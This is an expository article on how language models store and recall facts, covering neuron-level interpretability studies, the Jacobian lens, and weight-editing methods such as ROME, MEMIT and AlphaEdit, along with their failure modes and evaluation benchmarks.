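A second hypothesis was that the first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers then look up. If the pure version were true, a probe could not read the sport from the activations during the scrambling stage, but probe accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version, in which the early layers partly scramble the name, fitted the evidence better but was very hard to falsify.

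They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Holding it at its average value raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also activated on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it was not simply a baseball detector.

After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up. Their main explanation is that this kind of recall is memorisation. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan indicates basketball, so there is no rule for the network to learn and no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. They also had only 1,500 facts with which to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons. They recommended studying how the rest of the model uses the early layers' output, without trying to explain how those layers produce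 it.

### Reading what neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic took a different approach to individual neurons. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it.

In the key-value picture of an MLP layer, a neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed value vector. In many recent models, a can be strongly negative as well as positive. When a is negative, the neuron adds a vector in the direction of −w. To interpret a neuron, we therefore need to know how adding w or −w affects the words the model then produces.

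A simple method is to score w directly against the vocabulary, but this ignores everything that the later layers do. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many texts and positions:

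J(l) = average of ∂h(L)/∂h(l)

where l is the layer of interest and L is the last one. Multiplying w by J(l) estimates its effect on the final vector, which can then be scored against the vocabulary as usual. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the neuron tends to promote.

The lens has known weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that it reads out single tokens, so it handles multi-token concepts poorly. It also works best in a limited range of layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaging can also mislead, because, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) observes, an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add a great deal of noise, and they built an improved lens that mostly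 discards those positions. These weaknesses make it important that Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which agrees with the earlier finding by Niu and colleagues that suppressing a few "knowledge neurons" had little effect. However, the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across the network but still readable.

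The negative result from 2023 still stands, because the two studies explain different things. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how a network combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person. Shone and Dunlap can describe what the participating neurons write without knowing how the network computes when to activate them. Calling a neuron "readable" is also a fairly modest claim, because a neuron that promotes "France" is relevant to the Eiffel Tower but also to thousands of other facts.

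Their approach may still help explain some puzzling neurons. The baseball neuron from 2023 both promoted baseball and suppressed American football. It also responded to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", which seemed unrelated to baseball. A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that suppressing American football could be useful there, since American football has no goalkeepers.

### Are neurons the right unit?

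Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for neurons that same autumn. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence of neurons with several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata thinks most of these neurons instead started with one concept and extended to related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. He adds that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

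In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier. In a stricter test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

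In one reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Goodfire's model, the share rose from 7.8% to 12% when the count included an MLP block that processes every token. Larger models therefore use their neurons more selectively, but fully explaining a single prediction requires examining more of them.

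testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised the question of which texts the neurons had been tested on. Familiar text is the easy case, and the post proposes trying nonsense, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat safety training. There is also a general danger of finding meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that many standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues did compare neurons with random directions, and their simulation test is harder to pass with a merely plausible story.

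Results from image models are mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata argues that networks of that generation were messy because of their design. In another old image model, InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were. If he is right, the AlexNet result has little bearing on current language models.

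The dispute matters less for facts than it might seem, because both Goodfire and the Anthropic study allow that many neurons take part in a single recall, and neither has shown that a fact is stored in a single neuron.

### One neuron, two facts

Shone and Dunlap give an example that tests the idea that a fact is kept in a particular place. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

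This neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of input but writes "John" in both cases, so whether it counts as "clean" depends on whether one judges it by its inputs or its output.

Suppose an engineer wants the model to name Luke as the author of the fourth Gospel, and changes this neuron's output vector to promote "Luke". Because the neuron contributes to both facts, the edit would also push the model towards "Luke the Ripper". The edit might not even work for the Gospel, because other neurons would probably still promote "John".

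The two facts differ in the earlier computations that activate the neuron. The model represents a password cracker and a Gospel with very different vectors in the layers where it processes the subject, so an edit that depends on the subject's vector could change one answer without changing the other. This is a practical reason to edit facts at the subject, even if no single layer there contains the fact.

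## Rewriting a fact in the weights

ROME edits one matrix, the second in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the region where causal tracing had shown the strongest MLP effects. This matrix, W, has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. It turns the key k (the activations in the middle of the MLP) into the value Wk. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a researcher needs a key that stands for the tower, a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

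### Choosing a key and a value

The activations at "Tower" depend slightly on the text before the name. To average this out, Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, put the subject's name after each one, and took the mean of the activations at the name's last token. This mean is the key, k\*. The question comes later in the prompt, so it does not affect the key.

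No formula gives the value directly, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that also trains neural networks. The weights stay fixed during this search. The researcher replaces the layer's MLP output at "Tower" with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = −log P_z(Rome | prompt) + D(P_z, P)

where P is the unmodified model's probability and P_z is the probability with z in place. The first term shrinks as "Rome" becomes more likely after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", averaged over the random openings. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's predictions with and without z after the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is a". The search takes at most 25 steps, and the final z becomes the new value, v\*.

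The second term is necessary because the key identifies only the subject. A new value for that key replaces everything layer 18 contributes about the tower, including what kind of thing it is. The second term does not always prevent this loss. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Microsoft became the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game, and the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still treated it as a game after the same edit.

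A value can also fail in conditions that the search did not cover. Park and Jo edited masked diffusion models at the last subject token. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well as in comparable left-to-right models, but edits with longer answers often failed. For a new answer such as "Inter Miami", the search had optimised the value with both words masked, but during generation the model may fill in one word first and then predict the other with the first visible. Including these partly filled answers in the search restored much of the lost performance.

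### Solving for the new matrix

Many matrices map k\* to v\*, and most of them would ruin the layer's other outputs. ROME picks the one that disturbs those outputs least. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and let the columns of V be the matching values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, so that W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

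WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix, Ŵ, should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while meeting one strict condition:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, which here is a vector Λ with one entry for each of the 1,600 outputs. It changes the first equation to

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V, which nobody knows. With C as shorthand for KKᵀ, what remains is

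(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator, v\* − Wk\*, is the value the researcher wants minus the value the layer currently gives. C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which shows the directions the keys commonly point in. The update changes the layer's output in proportion to the dot product of the input with C⁻¹k\*. This vector resembles k\* but gives less weight to directions that many other keys share. The denominator scales the update so that the edited layer maps k\* exactly to v\*.

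The change to W is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. It can alter all 10.24 million entries of W, but its effect depends on only one direction of the input. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

The algebra works for any layer whose C has an inverse, whether or not that layer stored the tower's location before the edit. It guarantees only that k\* now retrieves v\*.

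### A two-dimensional example

The same formula shows what happens to every other fact. For another key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the edit that leaks into the other fact. It equals 1 for the edited key itself.

Suppose each key has only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre. If C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the update changes the output for each key in proportion to that key's dot product with the tower's key. For the Louvre, the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the Louvre also receives 60% of the push from Paris towards Rome.

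Suppose the update instead depends on a key's component along (0.8, −0.6). For the Louvre, this is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit doesn't affect it. For the tower, it is 0.8, so we divide the direction by 0.8 to get (1, −0.75), which delivers the full change. But the weight change is 25% larger than before, and a third fact with the key (0, 1), which the first update would have left alone, now receives −75% of the edit.

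The trade-off depends, through C, on how common each direction is. Suppose k is the Louvre's key, and keys like it are common enough that C equals the identity plus 9kkᵀ. The leak then falls from 60% to about 9%. With 99 in place of 9, it falls to about 1%, and the reading direction is close to (0.8, −0.6). ROME therefore protects common kinds of key better than rare ones.

### Keeping edits out of occupied directions

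Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turned this tendency into a strict rule. Their method allows an update to read only along directions that the preserved keys do not use. These directions make up the null space of the preserved keys, and a matrix P projects any update into it. If the Louvre's key is the only one to preserve, then

P = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying P by (0.6, 0.8) gives zero, so no update that has passed through P can affect the Louvre.

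Projecting the first update in the example changes its reading direction from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The Louvre is now safe, but the tower receives only 64% of the intended change. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of projection, which weakens an edit most when its key has a lot in common with the preserved ones. AlphaEdit reduces the problem by searching for the best update that already has the form ΔP:

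minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. In the example, the search can scale (0.64, −0.48) back up towards (1, −0.75). It could not insert a new fact whose key was (0.6, 0.8), because P removes that direction entirely.

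In two dimensions, preserving one more key that points in a different direction would leave no room for any edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues took their preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and these keys usually have at least a small component in every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures the overall size of those components, is below 0.01.

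Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the true null space normally contains only zero. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee requires an exact null space, and the approximate one it uses lets each edit leak a little. In their test of 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the leakage grew steadily and often exceeded that of methods without projection.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the strict condition with a second error term, so that old and new facts compete in a single least-squares problem:

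minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values. The solution is

Ŵ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the gap for each new fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight protects old facts better and inserts new ones less accurately. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would deliver only 50% of the change to the tower and leak 30% to the Louvre.

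*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which ROME solves under an exact condition and MEMIT under an approximate one. AlphaEdit belongs to the same family. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting unlimited weight on the new facts gives a ROME-type solution, while putting it on the old facts gives AlphaEdit's.

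The approximation also causes edits that share a subject to conflict. MEMIT computes each key from the subject alone, so changing both the tower's city and its architect produces one key with two different target values. A matrix cannot map one key to two values, so the least-squares solution is a compromise between them.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix make the model more robust. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had pointed to. For each fact, the method first finds the residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then closes one-sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 closes one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest, so each layer contributes about the same amount. Because a change in layer 3 alters the keys in layer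 4, the method runs the model again before solving for each new layer.

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by making 10,000 edits to GPT-J from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they had built for the ROME paper. After the edits, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases. Its specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, so the edits did some damage to facts about similar subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Each of these scores depends on which of two objects the model gives the higher probability, so random choice would give 50%. ROME had worked well for ten edits but had begun to degrade by 32. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours, partly because the code searched for the target vectors one at a time, though it could have done so in parallel.

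### Changing something other than one matrix

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all calculate a weight change at a chosen site. Other families of editing methods differ in what they change and when they do the computation.

Learned editors, such as MEND and the method of De Cao and colleagues, also change the model's weights, but they use a second neural network to produce the change. For each new fact, MEND takes the gradient that ordinary training would follow, splits it into a column and a row, and passes these to the second network, which has learned from many examples how to turn them into a good edit. Most of the computation goes into training this network. Editing is then fast, and in the test by Meng and colleagues MEND processed 10,000 facts in 98 seconds. But its performance dropped sharply after only six edits, and after 10,000, GPT-J behaved almost as if it had never been edited. Liu,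 Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that learned editors have a general weakness, because separate facts have little in common and an editor trained on some of them may need more training before it can handle others.

External memories store edits outside the original weights, which avoids damaging them. SERAC routes questions about edited facts to a store of edits and a small extra model. GRACE stores edits in a codebook, a list of separate entries that the model can look up while it runs. WISE adds a trainable side memory and divides the edits among separate parts of it to prevent conflicts. Liu and colleagues object that such methods keep adding knowledge without discarding what is out of date, so the system grows with every edit. These methods also leave "Paris" intact in the original weights, which makes them a poor choice for erasing private information.

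An edit in the prompt changes only the activations. The user, or a program acting for the user, writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before the question, and the effect ends with that run. To handle many facts, a system can store them outside the model and retrieve the relevant one for each question. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combined retrieval with training. They trained models once to reason step by step from whatever fact the system supplies, first on worked examples and then by rewarding correct answers. Later edits needed no further training, and the method handled 20,000 to 30,000 facts, but it still depends on retrieving the right one. Many researchers would not call this editing, since the model itself never acquires the new fact.

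Finetuning continues the model's training on the new fact. The basic version calculates how each weight affects the probability of "Rome", moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure protects other facts. When Meng and colleagues finetuned one MLP matrix in GPT-J on individual false facts, the model rated the new answer more likely than the original every time, but it got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. When they limited each weight's change to 0.00005, the model kept its answers about the other subjects, but the edit failed on about half of the reworded prompts.

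A common and cheaper form of finetuning is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For the GPT-2 XL matrix in the ROME example, B would have 1,600 rows and r columns, and A would have r rows and 6,400 columns. With r = 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 10.24 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, engineers can add BA to W permanently or keep it separate so that they can switch it off.

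ROME's update is also a product of this form, with r = 1. ROME calculates its two vectors from a formula for one chosen layer, whereas LoRA learns its matrices from text, usually in many layers at once and often including attention. LoRA can therefore change several stages of recall together. The small size of LoRA's update saves memory and computation but does not by itself make it precise. As the Louvre example shows, even a rank-one change can affect facts it was not meant to change.

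Finetuning can also use much richer material than a single sentence. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through stories and trained models to reason with them. Over five successive batches, the earlier edits faded only modestly, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, did not fall. Synthetic document finetuning goes further by training on many generated documents that assume the new claim is true.

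### How repeated edits damage a model

A model that needs regular updates receives its edits one after another, so each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this in GPT-J with up to 2,000 edits. Specificity declined continuously under both ROME and MEMIT. ROME made the model forget almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did, and was more likely to disable the model with a single bad edit.

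Editing facts can also damage a model's general language abilities. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and tested it on six general language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Scores were close to zero after editing with older methods, including MEMIT. AlphaEdit kept them near their original level through 3,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that result and continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy had fallen from above 97% to between 48% and 50% in all four models they tested, again no better than chance. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Its score on a test of when to refuse unsafe requests also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who only wanted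 to update facts could therefore weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

They could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% efficacy at 10,000 edits was real. The edited models also produced incoherent text after as few as 2,000 edits, even though their efficacy scores matched those in the original paper. The incoherence might come from damage caused by editing or from a fault in the published code.

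AlphaEdit failed almost completely on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the models' architectures are the cause. Gemma-2, for example, rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so later layers receive a different value from the one the editor wrote.

Several studies trace the collapse to the growth of the edited matrices. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that the norm of these matrices, a measure of their overall size, rises as edits accumulate. Penalising that growth kept general performance steady through 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The model's general abilities depend on each matrix's dominant singular directions, those in which it amplifies its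 input most, and repeated edits distort them. Filtering out the parts of an update that interfere with these directions reduced the damage.

Liu and colleagues worked out how fast the weights can drift under different update rules. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, every change can be about as large as the last, and the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of edits. Many newer methods also protect the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does with K_p. These keys accumulate inside the inverse matrix of the update formula, which shrinks the t-th change to roughly 1/t of the first. The total is then at most about

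1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

which grows like the logarithm of t. After 10,000 edits, this sum is only about 10. If a researcher instead solves for all the edits in a single batch, the total has a fixed limit however many there are.

This explains why batch editing with MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in their experiments, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 when the edits came one after another. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a sequential rule that gives the same matrix as a single large batch:

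W_new = W_old + λ(v − W_old·k)kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new key and value, and λ is the weight on new facts. A is a running total over the original keys and all the edited ones, including k. The rule corrects only the error that remains after all previous edits, and it doesn't need to store old facts because A summarises their keys. Rounding errors can still build up over a long sequence of edits and make the result differ from the true batch solution.

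The drift calculation assumes that the gap between the wanted value and the current one never exceeds a fixed size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. They found that larger weights lead the gradient search to larger values, and inserting those values makes the weights larger still. Growth can then be close to exponential, much faster than the linear worst case. They added one line of code that rescales every new value to a length typical of the original model, which let models take more than four times as many edits before failing.

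In *BetaEdit*, making each edit smaller, either by doubling the weight on old facts or by deleting the smallest entries of each update, slowed the drift but also made the model less likely to learn the new facts. Protecting the keys of earlier edits worked better, because it shrinks an update mainly where it overlaps with previous ones. The BetaEdit method protects these keys and also restores the penalty for disturbing original facts, since AlphaEdit had removed that penalty. It recalculates the protected directions about every 1,000 edits, and still worked after 10,000.

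Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that several other long-lasting editors rescale the gradients for new values using running statistics from all the edits so far. Performance collapsed at once when they removed this step. With it, early edits could even make later ones more successful. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts, which keeps edits from accumulating in the same few matrices. In its published examples, Llama 3 8B still answered correctly about both early and recent edits after 20,000 of them, while the comparison methods often lost the early ones or produced broken text.

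## When an edit counts as a success

Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights to change the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and wants to know whether the edit worked. Meng and colleagues scored their edits on efficacy, generalisation and specificity, which became the standard measures.

Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Generalisation is whether it still does so when the wording changes, as in "To see the Eiffel Tower, tourists should travel to". Specificity is whether facts that should not change stay the same. The usual test is a prompt about another subject with the same original answer, such as "The Louvre is located in the city of", which should still produce "Paris".

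The scoring is lenient because it only compares two probabilities. The tower prompts pass if "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", even if the model would write something else, and the Louvre prompt passes if "Paris" is more probable. Meng and colleagues combined the three scores in a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply lowers the result.

The CounterFact dataset contains 21,919 false statements to insert. It uses answers that start with a low probability, because earlier benchmarks often inserted answers to which the model already gave a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-ran ROME on 10,000 of the statements in GPT-2 XL. ROME inserted nearly every fact, raising efficacy from 21.0% in the unedited model to 100.0% and generalisation from 24.1% to 96.4%, while specificity fell from 78.6% to 76.0%. The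 harmonic mean of the three scores rose from about 29 to about 89.

The problem looked close to solved by the standards of 2022, but these tests leave out most of what a person would expect to change or stay the same if the tower really stood in Rome.

### Edits that spread too far

The Louvre prompt checks a different subject, not the tower's other properties, such as its architect. In an example from *Relation Also Knows*, ROME changed the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, and the model then also gave British answers to questions about his wife and other relationships.

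To measure this, Liu and colleagues asked about a different relation of the edited subject and checked whether the original answer still had a higher probability than the inserted object. They built the test from the unedited model's own top answers, so every model scores 100% before editing. After editing with ROME, the original answer was still more probable in 41.1% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 48.5% for GPT-J and 53.6% for Llama 2.

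This happens because ROME's key identifies only the subject. Liu and colleagues tried editing a later layer at the last token of the relation, where the model has access to both subject and relation. The score in GPT-2 XL rose to 78.5%, but generalisation fell to 71.5% and specificity for other subjects to 68.6%.

An edit can even affect prompts about something else entirely. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, moved the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. If the text had mentioned the Louvre, the model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts", and built a harder version of CounterFact, called CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each specificity prompt. A model might see "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is located in the city of". The results for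 GPT-J were:

| Model | Specificity on CounterFact | Specificity on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Finetuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent words in their input. ROME lost 46, so the extra sentence alone cannot explain its drop. The ranking also changed, with MEMIT best on the original test and plain finetuning, which generalises worse, best on the harder one.

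### Edits that do not spread far enough

Some other facts should change when the tower moves. Cohen and colleagues call these changes ripple effects, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests them along with some facts that should stay the same. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What the test checks after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling |
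| Compositionality I | Nicholas's profession is the profession of a sibling of Prince |
| Compositionality II | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Nicholas is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had succeeded on the original prompt, and only test questions whose supporting facts the model could already recall. The second filter meant that a model could not fail a question simply because it lacked the background facts.

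Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38% to 66% across the criteria. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more related facts to update. Larger models did better overall.

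Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights, beating ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. These models can therefore work out many of the consequences when they read the fact, but the weight edit fails to trigger the same reasoning. In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and produced a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

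*MQuAKE* tests longer chains of facts. One case changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. To do this, it has to go from the film to Watt, from Watt to his employer, the University of Glasgow, and from the university to Beijing.

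Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of questions that required a chain of facts. After editing with ROME, it correctly answered 7.4%, although it could recall 88.3% of the edited facts when asked about them directly. In 84.6% of cases, it could recall every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. The scoring was lenient, since a correct answer to any one of three phrasings counted as a success.

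A likely reason is that the question never contains the words "University of Glasgow". The edit takes effect when the model processes the university's name in a particular layer. If the model identifies the university only in a later layer, it has already passed the layer where the edit could help. When the model wrote out its reasoning, and so had a chance to write the missing name, accuracy after ROME rose to 19.9%. That was still half the accuracy of the unedited model when it also wrote out its reasoning.

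In simple experiments with GPT-2, the effect of an edit depended on whether the prompt named the subject. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model output "English" when the prompt named her, but still output "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model responded with the Colosseum to prompts about Rome that did not name the tower, and it still identified the famous tower in Paris as the Eiffel Tower.

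### Adding the word "not"

All these tests require the model to combine facts or ignore a distraction. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu et al.) uses a test simple enough that any successfully edited model should pass it. If a model has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, it should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model received 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They also tried the reverse experiment, inserting the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. Instead of comparing two probabilities, they required the model's output to match the new object exactly. The table shows how often Llama gave the new object, as a range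 across the nine methods:

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

A model that handled "not" correctly would score high in the left-hand column of percentages and low in the other two. On Wiki-CounterFact, the models rarely gave the new object after "is not", so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that every method collapses on every dataset. The models were still somewhat affected there, since under the looser measure the new object was more probable than the old one in 76–81% of the negated prompts.

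A second experiment kept the meaning of the edit but changed the form of the answer. The researchers showed the models complete statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether they were true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama answered "true" for 46–77% of the edited statements, and Qwen for only 27–37%. On MQuAKE, Llama answered "true" for 16–34%.

Liu and colleagues explain both results by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. In the classic example, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise exploits a shortcut in the network and contains nothing resembling a gibbon. The attacker finds this noise by searching for the smallest change that produces the wanted label. Editing methods also search for a small change that produces a wanted output. They specify when the model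 should say "English" but not when it should avoid saying it, so the search does not favour a change in meaning over a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English". The standard tests cannot distinguish the two, because the new object is always the right answer.

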